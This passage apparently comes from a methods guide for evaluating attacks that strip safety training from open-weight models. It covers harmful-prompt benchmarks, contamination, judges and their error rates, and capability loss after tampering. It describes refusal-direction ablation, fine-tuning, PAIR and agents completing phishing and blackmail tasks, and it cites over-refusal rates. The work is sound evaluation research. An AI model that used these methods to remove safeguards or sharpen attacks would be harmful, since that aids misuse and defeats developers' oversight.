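*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains 100 harmful behaviours, ten for each of ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Each behaviour is distinct, and a model could carry it out in text. Other sets have few prompts in some of these categories, such as government decision-making and tailored legal or medical advice. Ten prompts per category are enough for a balanced overall score but far too few for reliable scores by category.

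The most valuable part of JailbreakBench may be its 100 harmless prompts. Each shares a topic with a harmful prompt. For example, a request to plan a type of fraud is paired with a question about past cases of that fraud. A model that reacts only to alarming words will refuse both. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless prompts, while Vicuna, a model with weaker safety training, refused 9%. Running both sets of prompts on Llama 3 before and after an attack shows whether the attack also removed unnecessary refusals. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the harmless prompts are borderline, so a few refusals don't indicate a fault.

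Souly and colleagues built the StrongREJECT set because they were dissatisfied with older ones. They describe machine-written prompts as often repetitive, vague, impossible to answer, or not actually forbidden. They started with several existing sets, dropped categories that models almost always answered, such as lobbying, and removed near-duplicates. They then tested the remaining prompts on nine widely used models to find those that models readily answered, and removed unsuitable prompts by hand. This process left 25 of AdvBench's 520 prompts, though not all the others were removed as duplicates. The final set covers illegal goods and services, non-violent crime, hate and harassment, disinformation, violence, and sexual content.

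Llama 3 70B was one of the nine models used to filter the StrongREJECT prompts, so an unmodified Llama 3 will refuse nearly all of them partly because of how they were chosen. This is convenient for measuring an attack, because almost any compliance afterwards is new. But the initial refusal rate is weak evidence of how thorough Meta's safety training was, since prompts that the model readily answered were unlikely to pass the filter.

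The researchers also chose only prompts that a person with internet access could answer very well within an hour. This makes answers easy to check and safe to publish, but even a perfect score cannot show that a model gives dangerous knowledge that is otherwise hard to obtain. The set is also fairly small. The researchers calculate that 313 prompts give the average score to within 0.05 at 90% confidence in the worst case.

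*BeaverTails* (2023), by contrast, is a dataset of human preferences intended for training safer models. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), which uses 10,000 examples from it, describes it as red-teaming prompts with answers that people compared once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. These separate labels would also be useful to an attacker, because they identify answers that are both helpful and harmful.

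A drawback of BeaverTails as a test set is that two studies could easily both report testing on it but use different prompts. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* made its own split into training, development and test examples, and used a separate BeaverTails evaluation set for some experiments. An evaluator who uses BeaverTails should publish the identifiers of the test prompts and take particular care to check that the attack didn't train on them.

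### Contamination

A test prompt is contaminated if the attacker has already used it to build the attack. In fine-tuning, this means the prompt was in the training data, and in directional ablation, that it contributed to one of the two averages used to compute the refusal direction. A researcher can also contaminate the test prompts without training on them, by trying many versions of an attack and keeping the one that does best on those prompts.

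This last form is easy to overlook. Suppose 40 configurations of an attack all have a true ASR of 80%, and a researcher tests each on 100 prompts. Some will score above 80% by luck, and if their random errors are independent, the best will score about 88% on average. The researcher would then report an eight-point improvement that would disappear on fresh prompts.

Finding and testing the refusal direction requires three separate groups of harmful prompts. *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale, 2024) describes the method of Arditi and colleagues, in which subtracting the averages gives one candidate direction for each combination of layer and token position. With 32 layers and five positions, that is 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues chose among their candidates using validation prompts, both harmful and harmless, that had not gone into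 the averages. The final test needs a third group of harmful prompts that were not used in either step.

HarmBench sets aside 100 behaviours for developing methods and 410 for testing, and its rules forbid tuning an attack or a defence on the test behaviours or on any with the same meaning. Of the text behaviours, 80 are for development and 320 for testing. The 159 requests on which Arditi and colleagues tested their edited models are probably the test group's standard behaviours, of which there should be about 160.

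Prompt sets with different names can still overlap, because some include prompts taken from others. If an attack trains on all of AdvBench and is then tested on JailbreakBench, its training data includes the source of 18 of the 100 test prompts. If it succeeds on all 18 but on only half of the other 82, the reported ASR is 59%, compared with 50% on the prompts whose sources weren't in the training data. StrongREJECT has the same problem on a smaller scale, with 25 prompts from AdvBench.

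An evaluator can check for contamination in five steps:

1. List every harmful prompt used to train the attack, compute a direction or choose a configuration, and note which dataset each came from.
2. Remove exact matches with the test set, ignoring capitals and punctuation. JailbreakBench records the source of each behaviour, which makes borrowed items easy to find.
3. Search for matches in meaning. Souly and colleagues did this when building their set by converting each prompt into a vector with an embedding model and comparing the vectors' cosine similarity.
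4. Have a person read the closest pairs, since two prompts can share most of their words and ask for different things.
5. Remove the matches from the attacker's side and rebuild the attack. If that is too expensive, remove them from the test and report how many prompts remain.

The remaining prompts may still share topics with the training data, so it is also worth holding out whole categories, as described earlier for fine-tuning.

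### Prompts for one domain

General prompt sets can show whether a model has broadly stopped refusing, but they are poor evidence about a particular danger. Safety training may be stronger in some areas than in others, and the pattern differs between models, which an overall ASR would conceal. Mazeika and colleagues averaged results over many prompt attacks and found that misinformation was the easiest category to elicit from Llama 2 and GPT models, whereas the easiest for Baichuan 2 and Starling was the category covering chemical and biological weapons and drugs.

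A conclusion about a specific domain needs prompts from that domain. To claim that tampering makes Llama 3 help with cybercrime, for example, an evaluator needs enough cybercrime prompts for a usefully narrow confidence interval. Ideally, specialists write these prompts and grade the responses. A company that builds on Llama 3 for a narrow use should also test mainly for harms in that domain, such as financial fraud for a financial assistant. Evaluators have good reason to keep prompts on the most dangerous subjects private, but they can still publish the number of prompts, the categories and the grading rules.

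### Tasks for agents

All these prompt sets test the text a model writes. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as email or a web browser, that it can use over several steps. Harmful requests to an agent are requests to act, and a model that learned to refuse harmful requests in conversation may not refuse these.

Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale tested Llama 3.1 as an agent on 28 harmful tasks, including bribery, phishing, blackmail and disinformation. The agent could use simulated email, a simulated cryptocurrency wallet, a file system, a real search engine and a text browser. Depending on the task, they judged success by whether money had reached a certain wallet, whether the final answer contained a certain string, or whether the agent itself reported success.

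In ordinary chat, the unmodified 8B, 70B and 405B models refused all 28 requests for advice on how to do these tasks. With tools, the unmodified 70B completed 18 of the tasks, refused 7 and failed at 3. After the researchers removed the refusal direction, it completed 26. Most of the harmful behaviour was therefore present before the attack. Comparing the modified agent with the chat baseline would suggest that the attack added 26 completed tasks, when it added 8.

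The paper gives conflicting results for the unmodified 8B model. According to the text, it also completed 18 tasks, but according to a chart caption, it refused the majority. If the caption is right, the model completed at most 13, and ablation added at least 13. The 70B result is clearer, but with 28 tasks, the 95% interval around 18 successes runs from about 46% to 79%. The researchers looked only at final outputs, so they could have missed earlier refusals, and an agent's own claim of success is weak evidence. They describe the benchmark as small, and it is best read as showing that chat refusals don't reliably transfer to tool use.

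Agent tests also mix willingness with skill, because a task counts as a success only if the agent finishes it. Evaluators should report completions, refusals and other failures separately, and run harmless tasks with the same tools. Lermen and colleagues included harmless tasks, and both models did slightly worse on them after ablation, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### Which set to use

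A study that compares its results with past work should use the same harmful prompts as the earlier study, including the same subset, and the same system prompt. The prompts are often AdvBench for early fine-tuning attacks and HarmBench's standard test behaviours for directional ablation. An AdvBench score is fine for comparison with older results but shouldn't be the main finding of a new study.

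HarmBench's contextual behaviours are the best public option for measuring the severity of harm, though a claim about serious danger in one field needs prompts from specialists in that field. StrongREJECT is unsuitable for measuring severity because its questions were designed to have answers that are easy to find, but it is good for comparing how complete and specific a model's answers are after different attacks.

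For coverage, an evaluator should use the standard and contextual parts of HarmBench together and report results for each category. Their test portion has about 240 prompts, which is manageable even with many modified models to run. JailbreakBench is a reasonable substitute if computing time is short, and its harmless half is worth adding in any case. If the modified model will have access to tools, the evaluator should add agent tasks and test the unmodified model on them first.

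## Judging the answers

The attack success rate also depends on the judge, because judges define success differently. According to *JailMeter* (2026), studies have reported very different success rates for the same attack because their judging methods differed.

### Refusal phrases

The simplest judge searches each answer for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and counts the answer as a successful attack if it finds none. This takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same answer. But it also counts gibberish and off-topic answers as successes, because they contain no refusal. And it counts an answer as a failure if the answer includes a stock phrase in a warning but then gives the user everything they asked for.

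Souly and colleagues compared phrase matching with human ratings on 1,361 answers that four models gave under 17 prompt attacks. Five people rated how far the attack had succeeded in each answer, from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the median rating to a 0–1 scale. On average, phrase matching scored the answers 0.48 higher than people did. Its ranking of the attacks correlated at −0.39 with the human ranking, so an attack that it scored as strong was, if anything, more likely to be weak. The error may differ for tampered models, because some prompt attacks distort answers in ways that tampering does not, for example by translating the request into a rare language.

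### Safety classifiers

Meta's Llama Guard filters can also serve as judges, labelling each answer safe or unsafe. WildGuard, a similar model from another developer, separately labels whether an answer is a refusal and whether it is harmful, so evaluators can choose how to combine the two labels. *Mood Matters* (2026), a study of how the wording of requests affects refusals, counts an answer as a success only if WildGuard labels it both compliant and harmful.

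General safety classifiers can fail because, as Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, an answer can be toxic without providing what the user asked for, and a dangerous answer can be neutral in tone. Souly and colleagues found an extreme case in OpenAI's moderation tool. On answers that people had rated above zero, its average error was 0.76 out of a possible 1, so it missed most of the harmful help.

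Classifiers also differ in the kinds of harm they detect. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and WildGuard flagged fairly similar shares of answers overall (14%, 17% and 20%), but each was more sensitive to certain categories. Changing the classifier could therefore change the score for a single category, such as hate speech, much more than the overall rate.

### The HarmBench classifier

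The HarmBench classifier, which Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B, has the narrower task of predicting whether a model's answer is an instance of a harmful behaviour described in the classifier's input. An answer therefore gets no credit for being offensive in some unrelated way. In the test by Souly and colleagues, its scores averaged only 0.013 above the human ratings.

The HarmBench classifier gives only a yes or no and accepts flawed attempts, so it can't separate a thorough answer from a poor one. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of refusals, is stricter and requires substantial content that directly helps with the request. Part of the disagreement between the classifier and the human labels in *SORRY-Bench* may therefore reflect different definitions rather than classifier mistakes.

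### Language models with a rubric

StrongREJECT is a scoring method as well as a prompt set. It gives a general-purpose language model the request, the answer and written scoring instructions. The model records whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the software computes

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

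where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer that does not refuse and gets a 4 for specificity and a 2 for convincingness has rescaled ratings of 0.75 and 0.25, so it scores 0.5. A refusal scores 0, and so does gibberish with the lowest rating on both scales.

An average StrongREJECT score doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds. A model that gives ten mediocre answers, each scoring 0.5, has the same average as one that gives five perfect answers and five refusals, although the second model is more useful to an attacker. Evaluators should therefore report how the scores are distributed.

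In their own test, Souly and colleagues found that the rubric's scores differed from the human ratings by 0.077 on average, and by 0.196 for answers that people had rated above zero. The second figure is more relevant to a tampered model, which refuses less and so gives more of these answers. The test is more relevant to tampering than most because one of the four models was Dolphin, a version of the open-weight model Mixtral with its safety training removed.

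Replacing the language model behind a rubric can change its accuracy. Souly and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, and trained a small Gemma model on the rubric's scores for people who want to run the judge on their own computer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that a validation of the original judge does not automatically apply after such a replacement. *JailMeter*, for example, reports 97.3% accuracy for its judge on its own test set, but when Mu ran that judge and others on a different language model, none exceeded 95.2% on the same set.

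The language model may also refuse to judge. When Xie and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct to reason step by step before judging, it refused so often that its agreement with people fell well below chance. Mu used a model without safety training to reduce this problem.

Language models agree much more often on whether an answer complies than on how strongly it refuses. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B scored the same 140 answers. They agreed on compliance for 94.9% of them but gave the same graded refusal score for 41.3%. A small difference in average scores between two papers may therefore come from the judges.

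### Human raters

Researchers test all these judges against human labels, but people also disagree with each other. For *Intent Laundering* (2026), three experts labelled 100 answers as safe or unsafe. Pairs of experts agreed on 82% of the answers on average, and a language-model judge agreed with the experts' majority vote on 90%. A majority vote removes some of the individual errors that lower agreement between two experts, so the higher figure doesn't show that the judge was better than an expert.

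Raters need a written definition of success. Six authors labelled answers for *SORRY-Bench*, and they counted an answer as fulfilment if it gave real help after a disclaimer, but not if it promised help and then gave none. Human ratings can be inexpensive. Souly and colleagues paid $2,500 for five ratings of each of their 1,361 answers, or less than $2 per answer.

### Agreement beyond chance

A poor judge can look good when measured by how often it agrees with people. People labelled 73 of the 330 answers in *JailMeter*'s test set as successes, so a judge that always returned "failure" would agree with them 78% of the time. In Mu's comparison, the JailbreakBench judge, a language model that gives one overall verdict, reached 85.5% agreement on this set, but more than a third of the answers it marked as successes were failures.

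Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random at their usual rate. Suppose a person marks 50 of 100 answers as harmful, a judge marks 60, and they agree on 80. If both labeled at random at these rates, they would agree with probability $p_e = 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.5$, where the first term is the chance that both say harmful and the second is the chance that both say harmless. Kappa is then $(0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.6$. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

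Young cites kappas of 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for fine-tuned judges. These values come from Xie and colleagues, who collected 7,040 human labels and tested the judges on 4,400 of them:

| Judge | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0.37 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.39 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.53 |
| WildGuard | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 0.79 |
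| Fine-tuned language models | 0.81–0.84 |

The fine-tuned judges had an advantage because Xie and colleagues trained them on the other 2,640 labels, which came from the same six people. The judges' scores partly show how well they learned those people's standard, and may be lower under a different one. The test was also hard because half of the answers were to prompts that the researchers had reworded, translated or encoded.

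Later studies give quite different kappas for the same judges. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports kappas of 0.64 and 0.80 for the HarmBench classifier on two sets of human labels. WildGuard had a kappa of 0.83 on the 120 answers that the researchers labelled for *Mood Matters*, but only 0.44 on 140 answers from longer conversations in *MUSE* (2026). A kappa published for one set of answers may therefore not apply to others.

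Kappa also depends on how common harmful answers are. In *MUSE*, WildGuard agreed with another automatic judge on 98.3% of answers to direct requests, yet kappa was only 0.65. In *Mood Matters*, it agreed with people less often, on 91.7% of answers, but kappa was higher. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which was about 95% in the first case, where almost every answer was safe, and about 50% in the second. A judge will likewise tend to have a low kappa on an unmodified Llama 3 that refuses nearly everything, even if the judge rarely makes a mistake.

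### Correcting for judge error

Two error rates are more useful than kappa for interpreting a success rate. Sensitivity $s$ is the share of harmful answers that the judge marks as harmful. The false positive rate $f$ is the share of other answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. If the true success rate is $p$, the measured rate is

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1 - p)$$

Take a judge with 90% sensitivity and 10% false positives. If the true rate is 5%, the measured rate is

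$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.14$$

If the true rate is 60%, it is

$$0.9 \times 0.60 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.58$$

The judge almost triples the low rate and slightly reduces the high one. If these are the rates before and after an attack, the true increase is 55 percentage points but the measured increase is only 44. Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

For the two measured rates, this gives $(0.14 - 0.1)/0.8 = 0.05$ and $(0.58 - 0.1)/0.8 = 0.60$, as it should. Dividing by 0.8 also widens the confidence interval by a quarter, before allowing for uncertainty in $s$ and $f$.

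That uncertainty matters most when the measured rate is low. If the false positive rate is really 5%, the measured 14% corresponds to a true rate of 10.6%, twice the first estimate, while the measured 58% corresponds to 62.4%, close to the original 60%. A corrected rate below zero means either the assumed false positive rate is too high for these answers or the measured rate is low by chance.

When an attacker gets several tries, the judge needs a very low false positive rate on refusals. In *Mood Matters*, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of ten sampled answers complies. If the judge mistook 10% of refusals for compliance, and its errors were independent, a model that always refused would be counted as complying on $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, of prompts. Even a 1% false positive rate would give 9.6%.

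### Why tampered models are harder to judge

Most failed attacks on an unmodified model end in a plain refusal, which is easy to recognise. Tampering reduces refusals, so a larger share of failures are vague, evasive or incoherent answers. A judge that recognises refusals reliably can still misjudge these answers.

In this situation the correction can make the estimate worse. Suppose that 60% of a tampered model's answers are harmful, 10% are refusals, and 30% are useless but don't refuse. The judge catches 90% of the harmful answers, and wrongly marks 2% of the refusals and 30% of the useless answers. The measured rate is

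$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.02 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.632$$

An evaluator who had tested the judge only on an ordinary model, where nearly all failures were refusals, would assume a false positive rate of 2%. Their corrected rate would be $(0.632 - 0.02)/0.88$, or 69.5%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 63.2%.

Young's 2026 study provides the most direct evidence that judging changes after tampering. It covers five pairs of older and newer releases from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. Young edited the models' weights to remove refusals, then tested the models on 972 harmful prompts not used to make the edits. Young used WildGuard as the main judge and compared it with a second classifier, Qwen3Guard, and with matching on 33 refusal phrases.

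Phrase matching and WildGuard disagreed on about 8% of complete answers from the original models and about 28% from the edited models, while kappa fell from 0.73 to 0.39. Because raw disagreement also rose, the fall in kappa was not just a side effect of fewer refusals. Many of the edited models' long answers contained a disclaimer near the end, which phrase matching counted as a refusal and WildGuard did not.

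Phrase matching on only the first 100 tokens looked much better on average. Its average refusal rate across the 42 edited models was just 0.5 percentage points above WildGuard's, but this was because larger differences cancelled out. For a single model, the two rates typically differed by about 7 points, in either direction. Phrase matching could therefore easily rank two models in the wrong order.

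Counting every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful would also overstate the success rate. In the four main pairs, WildGuard labeled about 32% of the edited models' answers as refusals. The HarmBench classifier marked only three-quarters of the other 68% as harmful, so the success rate was about 51%, 17 points lower than the share of non-refusals.

Young found that newer releases were not consistently more resistant. After edits that removed refusal directions, the newer model in a pair had a refusal rate anywhere from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than the older one's. The result depended on the prompts as well as on the judge. For the Gemma pair, the newer model's refusal rate was 49 points higher on malicious-code prompts that Young had compiled, but 7 points lower on the public prompt sets.

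The 37-point increase was in the OLMo pair, where WildGuard may not be an independent judge because the same developer made both and used prompts from WildGuard's dataset in training OLMo. The increase was still 32 points when Qwen3Guard judged the answers, which makes the result more credible. But Young had no human labels for the edited models' answers, and says that nobody has validated WildGuard on such answers. The two classifiers agreed well, with a kappa of 0.82, but they can make the same mistakes.

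Judges can disagree about individual answers and still support the same conclusion. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three additional judges agreed with the main one on only 85% to 91% of a set of answers, but all four put the compliance rate under the proposed safeguard between 2.0% and 2.8%. Judges have few answers to disagree about when a model refuses almost everything, so this result is weak evidence that they would also give similar rates for tampered models.

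### Auditing a sample by hand

The safest remedy is to have people label some of the answers from the tampered model itself. A simple audit has five steps:

1. Write down what counts as success, with examples of disclaimers, partial answers and gibberish.
2. Separate each model's answers into those the judge marked as harmful and those it did not, and draw a random sample from each group.
3. Hide the judge's verdict and the name of the model from the raters.
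4. Have at least two people label each answer independently, report how often they agree, and settle disagreements by a third vote or discussion.
5. Weight the results by the size of each group.

Suppose the judge marks 300 of a tampered model's 400 answers as harmful, for an ASR of 75%. The raters read 50 of these and find that 40 are harmful. They also read 50 of the other 100 and find that 5 are harmful. The estimated number of harmful answers is

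$$300 \times \frac{40}{50} + 100 \times \frac{5}{50} = 250$$

This gives an ASR of 62.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 54% to 71%. The calculation doesn't require a separate estimate of sensitivity or false positives. Most of the uncertainty comes from the larger group, so more labels would be most useful there. The original model needs its own audit, because the judge may make different errors on its answers.

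Young suggests having people label 100 answers on which two automatic judges disagree and 50 on which they agree. For an error rate near 10%, 100 labels give an estimate within about 6 percentage points. The cases of agreement are included to catch errors that both judges make. Because the sample has a larger share of difficult cases than the full set of answers, its raw error rate should not be applied to the full set.

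*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also recommends testing a judge's stability by running it repeatedly on the same answers, and again after changing something that doesn't affect harmfulness, such as the formatting. Where possible, the final evaluation should use a different judge from the one that guided the attack, which would avoid the problem with Cao's reinforcement-learning results.

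## Measuring what the modified model can still do

An evaluation needs to measure the modified model's general utility and its competence on the harmful task, meaning whether its help would work, because even a perfect judge can't show that an attack produced a useful model. Utility is much easier to measure, so researchers often use it as an imperfect stand-in for competence.

ASR can even rank attacks in the wrong order. Suppose a model could answer 80% of a set of questions correctly if it didn't refuse. One attack gets it to answer 95% of them, but only a quarter of those answers are correct. Another gets it to answer only 60%, with its usual accuracy. The shares of all questions answered correctly are

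$$0.95 \times 0.25 = 0.24 \qquad\qquad 0.60 \times 0.80 = 0.48$$

The attack with the lower success rate yields twice as many correct answers.

### Testing general utility

MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, are multiple-choice tests that mainly measure knowledge. GSM8K consists of school math problems for which the model writes out its working and a final number. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

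Some of these tests are more sensitive to damage than others. A damaged model can still answer a multiple-choice question correctly as long as it gives the right letter a higher probability than the others, but an early mistake in a GSM8K solution usually makes the later steps wrong too. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) gives this as a reason to expect larger losses on GSM8K than on tests of knowledge.

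Removing the refusal direction can leave all these scores nearly unchanged. When Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of Llama 3 70B, its score fell by 0.1 percentage points on MMLU, 0.3 on ARC (a set of school science questions) and 0.4 on GSM8K. Changes this small could easily be due to chance. Its TruthfulQA score fell by 2.3 points. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects of safety training, so the edit may have changed how the model responds to such questions rather than what it knows.

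Young's results were less consistent. The 2025 study compared publicly available tools that remove refusals by editing weights, and measured the effect of three of them on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One tool tries many settings and looks for a compromise between few refusals and little change in the model's predictions. The other two make the edit in a single pass. The last three columns give the change in the GSM8K score, in percentage points:

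| Model | Original score | Search-based tool | First single-pass tool | Second single-pass tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6% | −4.5 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5% | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.9% | −18.8 | +1.5 | −0.4 |

Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so if the errors in two scores are independent, a difference of less than about 3.6 points could be chance. By that standard, the gain of 1.5 points could be chance, the loss of 4.5 is probably real, and the loss of 18.8 needs an explanation. The search-based tool's average loss of 7.8 points is a poor summary because most of it comes from Yi.

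The same edited Yi model lost only 1.6 points on MMLU. An evaluator who ran only that test would have concluded that the edit did little harm.

Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share some mechanisms inside the model. That is possible, but only one of the nine combinations shows a large loss, and Young made each edit only once. The scoring also required an exact answer format, so a model that still found the right number but presented it differently would have lost points too. Rescoring the answers with a more lenient rule would show how much of the loss is due to format. Young also edited Llama 3.1 8B but did not run these benchmarks on it, so the results don't show whether Llama 3 would behave like Yi or like Mistral.

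### The jailbreak tax

All these benchmarks use questions that the original model was willing to answer. The attacker cares about the questions it refused, which usually have no answer key that researchers can safely publish. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless biology and mathematics questions with known answers, either through a system prompt or by fine-tuning. They then attacked the models and counted the correct answers. They knew how well each model could have done because they had tested it before making it refuse.

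They call the lost accuracy the jailbreak tax:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{u_0 - u_1}{u_0}$$

Here $u_0$ is the original model's accuracy on all the questions, and $u_1$ is the accuracy among the answers that the attack obtained. Refusals don't count towards $u_1$, so the tax measures the quality of the answers separately from how often the attack works. If an attack works mainly on easy questions, the tax will look too low, because $u_0$ still includes the hard ones.

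The tax, meaning the share of a model's original accuracy lost under an attack, reached 92% in the worst case. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the GSM8K problems, but only about 8% of the answers obtained with PAIR were correct, a tax of 91%. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target complies. Filling the prompt with examples of compliant answers largely preserved accuracy, and so did fine-tuning the refusals away. The models had therefore kept their ability to solve the problems when they learned to refuse, and the poor answers under PAIR were due to the attack.

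An attack's success rate did not predict its tax. The tax also did not fall for larger models, including Llama 3.1 405B, or rise consistently as the mathematics got harder.

Refusals that researchers train into a model may differ from those its developer put there. To test a developer's safety training, Nikolić and colleagues reworded mathematics problems to mention bombs or drugs, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. Odd wording might confuse a model even without an attack, so they also wrote a version about unicorns and potions and kept only the problems that the model solved in that form. Attacks reduced accuracy on the bomb and drug version by up to 26%. This is much smaller than the 92% loss with artificial refusals, but it shows that attacks can also reduce accuracy when the refusals come from the developer's safety training.

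### Why the losses differ

The 92% and the near-zero changes for Llama 3 70B come from different kinds of attack. PAIR surrounds the question with new text, such as a role-play or an emotional appeal, without changing the model's weights. The researchers told the rewriting model not to alter the question, but the target still had to solve the problem within a distracting story. With tampering, the question stays the same but the model changes, so the loss depends on how much else the change disturbs. The 92% therefore does not measure the capability lost to fine-tuning or abliteration.

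The low tax for fine-tuning also needs some caution, because Nikolić and colleagues undid the refusals by training on legitimate questions and answers from the refused subject, which may have helped the model answer correctly. An attacker who trains on a few dozen harmful examples gets no such help on most subjects.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with weight orthogonalization on Llama 3. They asked the original and modified models 100 harmless trivia questions and had Claude 3.5 Haiku rate the answers. The fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals, and the drop was smaller in larger models. Orthogonalization made little difference to the scores. Fine-tuning on small harmless datasets also lowered the quality of the answers, so the damage seems to come from fine-tuning itself rather than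 the loss of refusals.

This agrees with Arditi and colleagues' results, and model size may help explain why their edit of a 70-billion-parameter model did so little damage to its capabilities. They also reject any candidate direction whose removal changes the model's predictions on harmless prompts too much, to limit such damage.

Weight edits can still reduce a model's capabilities. In Young's 2026 study of newer models, none of them Llama, the average change across five benchmarks was between −4.2 and +0.9 points for the 42 main edited models. In a separate test, Young adjusted the edit to compensate for the normalisation step that can restore part of a removed direction. With this adjustment, Gemma 4 31B lost 21.4 points on average and 53 on a programming test, although the adjusted edit was also a stronger attack that removed more refusals. For a new model, it is reasonable to expect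 a small loss and occasionally a very large one, and only testing the particular edited model will show which has happened.

### Effective dangerous capability

Dombrowski and her colleagues work at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation. Their toolkit combines willingness and knowledge in one number, which they call effective dangerous capability:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

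The toolkit measures accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the multiple-choice benchmark that Epifantsev and colleagues also used. It has nearly 4,000 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, most of them harmless in themselves. The toolkit takes whichever of the four letters the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so it gets an answer even from a model that would have refused. To measure compliance, it uses a separate set of 1,111 open-ended harmful requests in the same fields, written by a language model. StrongREJECT's scoring method determines whether the tested model complied.

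Take a model that answers 70% of the proxy questions correctly and complies with 5% of the harmful requests. After an attack, its accuracy is 68% and its compliance 95%:

$$0.70 \times 0.05 = 0.035 \qquad\qquad 0.68 \times 0.95 = 0.646$$

Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference, 0.611, the safety gap. Accuracy fell slightly, but the product rose more than eighteenfold because the model complied more often with requests it could already answer.

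The researchers compared the original and modified versions of five Llama 3 models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.1 405B, and reported the biology results in most detail. Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the 1B to about 85% for the 405B, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, while the modified models complied with up to 95%. Accuracy multiplied by compliance rate was therefore below 0.05 for most of the original models, whatever their size, but it grew with size in the modified models. Tests of only the released versions would not have shown this growth. The researchers could fine-tune only a quantized version of the 405B and could not orthogonalize it, so the result for the largest model depends on fine-tuning alone.

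Once compliance is near its ceiling, the remaining growth must come from accuracy. If the 1B and the 405B both complied 95% of the time, their products would be about 0.52 and 0.81. But a model that picks letters at random gets 25% of four-option questions right, so a model that knows nothing and always complies would still score about 0.24. Counting only the accuracy above chance, as a share of the possible range, gives

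$$\frac{0.55 - 0.25}{0.75} = 0.40 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.85 - 0.25}{0.75} = 0.80$$

On this scale, the 405B's knowledge score is twice the 1B's, but its uncorrected score is only about one and a half times as high. The uncorrected product therefore overstates the danger of small models and understates how quickly knowledge grows with model size.

The gap also has to be read alongside the levels of compliance before and after tampering. Llama 3.3 70B has a smaller gap only because its safeguards were weaker to begin with, and it complied with far more harmful requests than the other original models. A model with no safeguards would have a gap of zero and could still be the most dangerous one tested. The level after tampering is therefore the better guide to what an attacker gets.

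### What multiple-choice questions leave out

The share of requests that a model would answer correctly equals its accuracy times its compliance rate only if the two are independent. With 60% accuracy and 50% compliance, the product is 0.30. If the model complied mainly with requests it would answer incorrectly, the true share could be as low as 0.10, and if it complied mainly with those it would answer correctly, as high as 0.50. The range is much narrower after a successful attack. With 68% accuracy and 95% compliance, the true share must lie between 0.63 and 0.68.

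A more serious limitation is that the product applies accuracy measured on one set of questions to another set. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure will be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones in WMDP. Epifantsev and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, since Llama 3.1 8B was about as accurate on the questions it would refuse when they were open-ended as on the others. But that comparison also gave the model multiple-choice options, so it provides little evidence of whether the model could have written a good answer unaided.

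WMDP tests whether a model can recognise a correct fact among four options, which is much easier than producing a complete answer. It doesn't test whether the model can choose an approach, put many steps in the right order and work out what went wrong when a step failed, all of which someone attempting a harmful task would need. A low score is better evidence of safety than a high score is of danger, because a model that can't recognise the basic facts probably can't plan with them either.

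The trivia test shows that the multiple-choice proxy can miss real damage. The fine-tuned Llama 3 models kept nearly all their WMDP accuracy, while the quality of their written answers fell by 10 to 30 points. The product would not reflect that drop. Because the trivia questions were harmless, the test does not measure the loss on harmful tasks, but it gives good reason to doubt that the multiple-choice score captures that loss.

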